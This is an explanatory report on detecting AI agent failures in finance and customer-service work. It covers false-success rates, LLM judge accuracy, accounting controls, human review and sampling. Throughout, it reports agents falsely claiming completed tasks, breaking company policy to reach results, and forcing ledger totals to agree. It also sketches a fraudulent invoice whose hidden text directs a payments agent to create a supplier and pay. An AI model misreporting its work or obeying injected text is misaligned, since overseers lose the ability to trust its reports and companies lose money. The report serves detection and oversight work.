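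US financial regulators mostly apply their existing record-keeping rules to AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. A broker that stores records electronically can meet the rule by using a system that logs every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. This guidance creates no new rule, and it is for brokers, so it does not cover the finance department of a manufacturer or retailer.

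## Experiments on automatic failure detectors

A company that keeps a million traces a year cannot pay people to read them all, so a program has to pick out the runs that look wrong. False successes are hard to detect because the agent's final message looks like one from a successful run.

### How many finished tasks are not finished

Laksh Advani measured false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, published in June 2026. The larger of its two data sets has 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer or a telecom company. The agents ran on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's checks of the final state classed 8,146 runs as successes and 1,730 as failures.

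Advani searched the last message of each failed run for stock phrases. A failure counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". This gave 616 false successes and 753 admitted failures. The other 361 were ambiguous because the message matched both lists or neither. A person who read 200 of the unambiguous runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

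| Tasks | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of runs that look finished |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |

The last column matters most to a company, because the company can see that a run finished but not whether it worked. Across all tasks, there were 616 false successes and 8,146 true ones, so about 7% of the runs that looked finished were false successes (616 / (616 + 8,146)). This leaves out the ambiguous runs and assumes that every true success looked finished. If all the ambiguous runs looked finished too, the share would be about 11%.

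In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system, so a false claim is easier to expose. That may be why false success was so rare there. But only one set of tasks gave the customer this ability, it had only 15 false successes, and it differs from the other sets in other ways too.

False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before acting. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

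The second data set comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. Its agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all now old. The agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field, so Advani did not need to search for phrases. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent reported success.

This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two wrote "success" every time they finished. It also leaves out runs that ended without a status. The two designs reported success 2,014 times, so about 71% of those reports were false. The customer-service results are a better guide for a company using a recent model.

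### Why LLM judges missed false successes

The usual way to monitor agents is to have an LLM judge read each run. Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 of the customer-service runs. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with its confidence in that verdict. Some prompts included a checklist or instructions to review the run turn by turn, and others left out the final message or everything the agent had written.

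The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without access to the final message, separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The same model scored 0.58 when it could see the final message and 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

Confident wording swayed the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points more likely to be complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, even when both runs had failed.

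The 200 AppWorld runs in this test had all failed. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. The judges saw only a list of tool calls, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that judges took long activity as a sign of completion. But a perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored an AUROC of 0.5, so the 0.54 is weak evidence of how well judges detect failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, as low as 0.27, are more informative, because they mean it usually rated the runs with false claims as more complete than the runs with admissions.

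*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports a similar result on 660 runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Ranking the runs by the probability of failure it assigned gave an AUROC of 0.43. The judge had little evidence for telling failed runs from successful ones, because both can end with the same polite hand-off to a human.

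### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained simple classifiers on labelled runs. They give extra weight to words and word pairs that are common in one run but rare in the others, then learn which of these are typical of false successes. On tasks outside the training data, one such classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. A neural language model trained for the same job did no better.

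When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. That precision applies only where about 7% of finished runs are false successes.

According to Advani, the best judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up nearly half of its runs but only about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs would have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, and it was 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge.

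Another problem is that the labelling method required a completion phrase in every false success but not in every true success. A classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising those phrases, and a judge that treats them as evidence of success would score badly. Two checks suggest that the classifier did not rely on these phrases alone. Removing the 30 most important words and word pairs lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and hiding the final message lowered it from 0.934 to 0.924. Both checks used an easier test, in which the same tasks could appear in training. A stricter check would compare false successes only with true successes that contain the same phrases.

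The AppWorld classifier read sequences of tool calls and reached 0.95. In false successes, agents typically read a lot of data and then declared the task done, while agents that admitted failure had often tried the same change several times. However, the classifier's test sets add up to exactly the 1,879 failed runs, so it predicted only whether a failed agent had written "success" or "fail", which a company can read in the status field. The 0.95 does not show how well the classifier would separate false claims of success from true ones.

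Classifiers based on word counts also transfer poorly between fields. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, a classifier scored only about 0.69. With 50 to 100 examples of each class from the new field, the simplest version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. If 7% of finished runs are false successes, a company would have to check about 1,400 finished runs against its records to find 100 of them.

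Changing the customer can affect a detector's performance as much as changing the field. Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that measures how far a run's text is from the text of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when a smaller open model did. Real customers may write differently from both models.

Naagarajan and Streif had more success using the model's internal states, the numbers inside it as it chose each action. Their detector compares these states with those from successful runs and scored 0.79 on the same 660 runs. On failures without even a tool error to reveal them, it scored 0.62. A company can use this method only if it runs an open model itself, because commercial services do not give customers access to the internal states.

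### Judges that agreed with people

Other papers report much better judges. In OfficePrism, the simulated company, the judge agreed with people 98.7% of the time. For AlphaEval, which is built from real company tasks, Lu and colleagues had two experts and a judge (Claude Opus 4.6) decide whether reports met 1,000 separate requirements.

Lu and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If *o* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge and the stricter expert agreed on 85.0% of the requirements. They would have agreed on about 50.5% by chance, so their kappa is (0.850 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.70. The judge's kappa with the more lenient expert was 0.78. The two experts' kappa with each other was 0.69, so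 the judge agreed with each expert at least as well as the experts agreed with each other.

For OfficePrism, Liu and colleagues also describe an audit in which people and the judge agreed on 148 of 150 cases. That is 98.7%, so the headline figure probably comes from this audit. The audit covered only one combination of model and harness, and the judge passed 82.4% of that combination's replies. If people passed the same share, chance agreement would be 71% and kappa about 0.95, which is still excellent.

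The judges in OfficePrism and AlphaEval had an expected answer or a list of requirements. That cannot fully explain their better results, because a full task specification barely helped the judges in Advani's study.

The judges also had to answer different questions. OfficePrism's judge assessed only the reply, not the database. AlphaEval's judge considered one requirement at a time. Advani's judges had to give a single verdict on a whole run, including whether the final records were correct. A list of expected actions helps with that only if the judge compares it with the agent's calls one by one.

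The share of failures among the test cases also matters, because when failures are rare, agreement and accuracy can be high even if the judge misses every failure. A judge that approved every finished run in the customer-service data would be right about 93% of the time.

The tests also measured the judges against different standards. Advani used the final state, whereas the other two used the judgments of people who read the same text. A false statement, such as the report in OfficePrism that the automatic email reply was off, can mislead a person as well as a judge.

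The judges in Advani's study were also mostly older models, and current ones may do better. Some of the difference comes from the kind of failure. In Dubey (2026), *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs, which corresponds to an AUROC of at least about 0.75. It caught every run where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those where a tool had returned corrupted data.

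A company can test its own judge on a sample that includes runs that ended in a confident message but left the records wrong. If 7% of finished runs fail this way, a random sample of 150 would contain only about ten of them, too few to measure how often the judge misses them.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Once a company knows that a run failed, someone has to find the cause. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark for automating this search. It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, according to *DeFA* (2026), and a method has to name both the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best result for naming the agent was 53.5%. Naming the step was much harder:

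| Method | Teams designed by a program | Teams designed by hand |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original study, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on its own | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT, June 2026 | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The last two rows come from *FALAT* (2026), which describes a method that follows the dependencies between steps. Even when the method picks the wrong step, its choice is usually close to the right one. That can be enough in practice, because if the method is within three steps of the error in a run of 100, an engineer who starts there has to read only seven steps.

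TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, measures how well models locate and classify each error in 148 traces. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

A method can score well without analyzing the run. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a rule that always names the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the failures in those tests were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing the task. If a purchasing agent never orders the laptops, for example, no single step caused the failure, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent stopped, which is normally near the end.

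A program used replay to find which failures have a true decisive step. After each change the agent made to the database, it tested whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. The decisive step is the first change after which they no longer could. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one. On failures with a decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than guessing.

Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose subtracting the accuracy of the best position rule from a method's score. If always naming the last step is right 75% of the time, a method with 80% accuracy gains only five points from reading the run. After this correction, the methods they tested gained nothing on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

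Newer benchmarks are designed to have better labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run. The benchmark includes only errors that turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is known. But an inserted error may be easier to find than one an agent makes by itself.

Human annotators can label natural failures, but they don't always agree. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) covers 486 natural failures that people annotated. On 400 customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, the annotators nearly always chose the same step (kappa 0.91). On 86 programming runs, which averaged 120 steps, kappa fell to 0.67. Annotators may well disagree similarly about long business tasks. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) adds that human labels are expensive and may require expert knowledge of the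 task.

### Warnings during a run

A detector that works while the agent is running could stop a bad order before it goes out. Dubey built one that learns only from runs without failures. At each step it uses the text, the tool calls and, where available, confidence scores for the model's words. It predicts the next step from the previous ones and measures the prediction error.

One surprising step is seldom a reason for alarm, so the monitor keeps a running total of surprise scores. At each step it adds the new score and subtracts a fixed allowance, but the total never falls below zero. If the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm triggers when the total exceeds 3, a single score of 2 raises the total from zero to 1.5, and normal steps bring it back down. A score of 1 at every step adds 0.5 each time and triggers the alarm at the seventh step.

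Dubey tested versions of this monitor on 2,823 runs, mostly by small open models. On one set of runs, he compared the monitor with fixed checks that use no statistics. One check recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another tests whether the agent made every tool call the task requires.

| Detector | Failures caught | Healthy runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
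| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Recalculated totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so he collected 120 more runs and applied the checks unchanged. They caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. The checks raised no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%.

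The checks worked so well partly because the tasks suited them. Someone has to list the tool calls each task requires, which is easy for a purchase order but hard for a market report. The checks would also miss a wrong number that a tool returned in the correct format, because the agent's total would agree with it. Catching that error requires comparing the number with a source outside the run.

The monitor's main advantage is its low overhead. It takes less than a millisecond per step, whereas a judge that reviewed every step would add a model call each time. But the monitor needs to be calibrated on normal runs from each deployment. When Dubey calibrated it on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, it did no better than guessing and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's runs, its AUROC was 0.89. A company that changes its agent's model would therefore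 have to collect new healthy runs before it could trust the alarms again.

The monitor is also less likely to catch failures that end soon after the first error. On a collection of runs from another project, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of that error. With the alarm level set to allow about 5% false alarms, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures, no more than random flagging would. It caught 51% of those that continued for at least nine steps after the error. A purchasing agent that enters the wrong supplier number and sends the order two steps later would probably finish before the monitor raised an alarm.

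Flagging a failure is more useful if the agent can then correct it. Dubey took 55 wrong runs that the checks had flagged, returned each to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue. A plain second attempt succeeded 16% of the time. Telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%, which lifted the success rate over all 120 runs in the experiment from 52% to 73%. Adding the recalculated figures to the message did not help further. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so the retries spoiled none.

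That result is more encouraging than those of the ledger tests, where similar feedback seemed to lead some models to force their totals to agree. Dubey's agents could go back to reliable tool results instead of contradictory documents. When a tool was broken, a second attempt fetched the same bad data.

### Right results reached by breaking the rules

An agent can also break a rule and still leave the right records. If a purchasing agent orders the right laptops from the right supplier without the required approval, a check of the order alone will miss the violation. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*.

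GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 each ran tau-bench's airline and retail tasks four times. A GPT-5 judge then read the runs together with the company policy and the correct solution. A successful run still counted as a success only if the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

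| Model | Retail: before | Retail: after | Airline: before | Airline: after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model and the tasks, 27% to 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. Excluding these successes also changed the models' ranking. Mistral Large 3 completed more retail tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, but fewer without a violation.

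The models tended to break different rules in the airline tasks. GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action that the policy did not allow. Kimi K2 Thinking mostly misdescribed the policy to customers, and Mistral Large 3 often gave wrong data, such as invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. A company could therefore choose its checks to suit the model. A program can block a forbidden refund, but catching a false statement about the refund policy requires checking the conversation.

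Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. Some of the false alarms came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable". This judge was given the policy, checked for specific violations and had to name the turn where each occurred, which may explain why it did much better than a judge asked for one overall verdict. But its miss rate is unknown, because the researchers did not report a similar review of the successes it had cleared. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, so if it was lenient, its 27% is too low.

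Any violation disqualifies a run, whether it is an unanswered question or an unauthorised refund, so the figures of 27% to 78% are not rates of serious breaches. A few successes were accidents of the simulation. In some of them, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried it out. The run counted as a success because the correct solution did not include that action.

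No run can be both a false success and a corrupt success, because the final records are wrong in a false success and right in a corrupt one. If 7% of 1,000 finished runs were false successes and 27% of the rest were corrupt successes, a perfect check of the final records would find the 70 false successes but approve about 250 runs in which the agent had broken a rule. To find those runs, a company would have to compare each run's trace with the company's policies. These numbers are only illustrative, because the two rates come from different models and versions of the benchmark.

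## Human review and accounting controls as detectors

Accountants developed controls to catch wrong orders and payments long before companies had AI agents. These controls compare records from different sources or divide a task between people, and they work in much the same way whether a clerk or an agent made the error. COSO, a US group of accounting and auditing associations, builds on them in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), which applies the 17 principles of the group's 2013 control framework to generative AI instead of creating a separate set of rules.

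### Five controls and the errors that pass them

In a three-way match, a company compares a supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note before paying. Separation of duties means that the person who requests a purchase cannot also approve it and pay for it. An approval limit sends any order above a set amount to a manager. In a reconciliation, the company compares its own ledger with somebody else's record, such as a bank statement or a supplier's list of unpaid invoices. A price floor is a rule in the sales software that rejects any price below a minimum.

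| Control | Agent error it catches | Agent error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way match | Paying for 20 laptops when 15 arrived | A plausible order to the wrong approved supplier |
| Separation of duties | Paying a supplier that the agent invented | A wrong quantity that the approver accepts from the agent's summary |
| Approval limit of $10,000 | An unapproved order for $19,000 | Two orders for $9,500 each |
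| Bank reconciliation | A payment the agent reported but never sent | A real payment booked to the wrong account |
| Price floor | A metal cube priced below cost | A refund that gives back the whole price |

A three-way match compares the purchase order, delivery note and invoice. An order to the wrong approved supplier passes because the supplier delivers what the agent ordered and invoices it correctly. A duplicate order also passes because it has its own delivery note and invoice. Only the person who requested the goods is likely to report the duplicate, for example after receiving forty laptops instead of twenty.

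The controls also act at different times. A match, an approval or a price floor can stop an error before any money moves, but a monthly reconciliation may find it weeks later. The software has to enforce the price floor, because an agent may not follow a pricing rule on its own, as Claudius showed with its discount codes in Anthropic's office shop.

### One agent with every permission

These controls depend on records that come from different people. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company can lose this protection by letting one agent create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments.

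Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice for $8,000 from a firm the company has never used, with hidden text telling the agent to add the firm as a supplier. An agent with access to email, purchasing and payments could create the supplier record, write a purchase order that fits the invoice, mark the goods as delivered, approve the invoice and pay it. The three-way match would succeed because the agent wrote two of the three documents. The bank reconciliation would also succeed, because the ledger and the bank statement would both show $8,000. A mistake can pass the checks in the same way without any fraud, for example if the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and then checks the invoice against its own wrong order.

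Splitting the work between two agents helps only partly. If both run on the same model and read the same email, they may make the same mistake, much as Claudius and its supervising agent shared many blind spots. A count by warehouse staff is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the email.

Microsoft's Payables Agent reads inboxes, matches invoices to suppliers and prepares them for approval, but it does not authorise payment by itself, according to ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop*. For agents that do move money, PYMNTS's *The $100 Million CFO’s Playbook for Onboarding AI Agents* recommends spending limits, transaction caps and a way to withdraw permissions instantly. An agent needs a daily limit as well as a cap on each payment, because with a $500 cap alone it can still lose $100,000 in 200 payments.

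Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, told The Daily Upside that employees who configure AI tools should not also approve the accounting results. Otherwise, one employee could raise an agent's payment limit and then approve the payments it makes.

### How often reviewers catch silent errors

In most of these arrangements, a person gives the final approval, so their value depends on how often that person notices an error. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports a survey in which 26% said AI errors had reached the board or an outside audience, which means the errors got past whatever review the company had.

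The most detailed recent experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), comes from programming. It had 36 people complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 planted errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

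Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so five more minutes of reading would not necessarily have revealed the error.

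In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict which employees would leave a company. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up a "likely to leave" label from some of the data and then predicted that label from the same data, so its accuracy of over 90% was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. The study is small, and Ma and colleagues treat its findings as hypotheses.

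### Reviewers who copied a biased recommendation

Human review is the usual safeguard in hiring. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), the university's researchers tested how much protection this gives. They recruited 528 people online, who each screened applicants for up to four jobs. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four of the candidates were equally qualified; two of these were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard the answers of people who weren't paying attention.

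After a first round without AI, participants saw simulated AI recommendations. The moderate level of bias matched what the researchers had measured in three real models. Because participants had to choose three people, they nearly always favoured one group, and the table shows how often they favoured the White candidates for the better-paid jobs.

| AI's recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
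|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Non-White candidates only | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, human review removed none of it. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were about 45% less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. The university also reports that bias fell by 13% among people who first took a test of their unconscious associations. However, none of the paper's direct comparisons for this effect was statistically significant, so it is weak support for bias training.

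The participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake, but there is still reason to expect the same result in a company. The candidates were equally qualified, so no single choice was wrong, and a recruiter who reviewed one shortlist at a time would find nothing to correct. The bias appears only when someone adds up the decisions and compares selection rates.

### Time pressure, volume and confident wording

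Giving reviewers more time does not reliably stop them from following wrong AI advice. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and the rate was about the same with and without time pressure, though the experts' errors were larger under pressure. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot that was sometimes set up to give wrong answers. In the first of three experiments, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Time pressure, payment for correct answers and immediate feedback all changed how well people did, but none eliminated this pattern.

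The effect of volume on human review is harder to isolate. A Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments, in which a debt collector wins because the other side never responds. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that court attorneys spend four minutes on each case to check more than a dozen requirements, or under 20 seconds per requirement. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. People wrote these filings, and factors other than volume may have contributed to the errors, but a finance team reviewing thousands of agent-prepared invoices would have similarly little time for each check.

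A run of correct work also seems to lower attention. When a silent error came directly after a task with a visible failure, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people also tried less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. This is risky because confident answers can be wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three systems on 60 questions about Indian contract law. Meta AI, whose average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10, gave wrong answers with high confidence to 31.7% of the questions. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, did so for 6.7%.

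Labeling a score as AI-generated can affect whether reviewers correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told some that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the teachers, more than 1,300 in Greece, were more likely to leave an unfairly harsh grade in place if they thought it came from AI.

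Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues' participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. Gies Business (2026) describes experiments in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate discounted good AI-based advice. If a company simply tells its staff to distrust the agent, they may therefore dismiss correct warnings along with false ones.

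### Review that works

Worledge and colleagues also built an assistant for the court that runs on GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and shows the quotation or table from the case files that supports the answer. A program first confirms that the quotation appears in the files. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case, and randomly assigned half the reviews to students with the assistant.

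Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and spent about 37 seconds on it, compared with 49 for students without the assistant. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the debt balance. They caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the collector had asked for more money than it was entitled to, while students without the assistant caught 11 of 18. They followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they were at least as accurate as the assistant itself on six of the seven requirements.

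The design probably explains much of the difference from the programming experiment. The students answered one narrow question at a time with the evidence beside it, and comparing a date with a quotation is much quicker than searching 55 pages for the date. The programmers saw a passing check and had to think of their own tests. An equivalent design for an agent's purchase order would show the approver the supplier's offer, the request and the budget next to the matching fields of the order, instead of the agent's summary.

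People assisted by AI do not always do better than people working alone. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found this in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, which compared teams assessing whether social science research was reproducible. Quotations also do little to reveal omissions. A reviewer can find a missing authority in a legal draft only by redoing the research (*From Process to Evidence*, 2026), which is why fixed checklists are so useful for contracts.

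A company can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting some in their queue and making sure the software blocks them before they take effect. If reviewers approve 18 of 30 orders containing planted errors, their miss rate is about 60%. The planted errors may also help keep reviewers alert.

### What 300 clean actions show

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, nobody can read them all, but a random sample can show how many are wrong. Suppose an accountant checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

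*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

If an accountant checks about 300 randomly chosen agent actions and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. At 10,000 actions a day, a 1% error rate still means about 100 errors daily. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or ten errors a day, the accountant would need to check about 3,000 actions and find no errors.

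This calculation assumes that the accountant recognises every error in the sample. If reviewers catch only 39% of errors, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with a true error rate of about 2.5% (0.0099 / 0.39), or 250 errors a day. The sample also covers only one version of the agent, so a new sample is needed after any change of model or instructions.

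### Sampling by risk

A random sample spends most of its time on small routine actions. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 actions are high-risk, such as payments to new suppliers or changes to bank details. Of these, 3% are wrong, at an average cost of $2,000. Of the 9,000 routine actions, 0.5% are wrong, at an average cost of $50. The agent therefore makes 75 errors a day, a rate of 0.75%. With time to check 300 actions, the company could expect these results:

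| | Random sample | High-risk actions only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors found | 2.25 | 9 |
| Cost of those errors | about $1,870 | $18,000 |
| Error rate in the sample | 0.75% | 3% |

Checking only high-risk actions finds four times as many errors as checking the same number of actions at random, and the errors found cost nearly ten times as much in total. But the 3% error rate among high-risk actions is four times the agent's overall rate, so it is not a good estimate of that rate. Checking only high-risk actions also misses errors in routine ones, even if the agent begins to book every software subscription to the wrong account.

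The company can get most of both benefits by checking 200 high-risk actions and 100 randomly chosen routine ones each day. It then estimates the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of all actions, here 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.75%. One day's 100 routine actions are too few for a good estimate, but after 20 days the company would have checked 2,000 and found about ten errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.9% for the routine error rate.

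### Combining the checks, and what they cost

Software can apply the price floor, the approval limit and the three-way match to every action, so staff deal only with the ones that fail. Automatic flags and risk rules then pick out suspicious actions among those that pass. Reconciliation finds payments that are missing or that nobody can explain, including some that no flag caught. Reviewing a random sample lets the company estimate how many errors the other checks missed. When the sample turns up an error, the company can add a rule that would have stopped it.

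PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop* describes a similar division, in which routine supplier payments go through automatically and people review large amounts or unusual countries. COSO's guidance similarly suggests matching the amount of human review to the risk of each use, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*.

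Here is what the combination might cost at 10,000 actions a day, with assumed numbers and times:

| Work for staff | Items a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged and high-risk actions | 200 | 5 | 16.7 |
| Unexplained differences from reconciliation | 60 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Random sample of routine actions | 100 | 5 | 8.3 |
| All three | 360 | | 35.0 |
| Checking every action instead | 10,000 | 5 | 833.3 |

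The combination needs four or five full-time people, while checking everything would need over a hundred. Alyona Mysko, who runs the finance software company Fuelfinance, makes a similar point in The Daily Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?*, saying that a company gains nothing by going from doing every line to checking every line. She says clear rules about exceptions can reduce the work from 3,000 rows to ten, but only a random sample would show how many of the other 2,990 rows were wrong.

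Whether an action is worth reviewing depends on how much damage a mistake would do. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an existing error, fixing it takes ten minutes, and a missed error causes 600 minutes of work later. Finding the error then saves 590 minutes, so checking is worthwhile if the agent is wrong more than 5/590 of the time, or about 0.85%. If a missed error causes only 60 minutes of work, the threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%. By this reasoning, a company should review payments to new suppliers even when the agent is rarely wrong, and can leave many small bookings to the sample.

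The rule works only if reviewers know the agent's real error rate. Lijo tested how a false error rate affects an AI reviewer checking drafts that contained nine figures each. When told that the drafts were wrong one-tenth as often as they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate.
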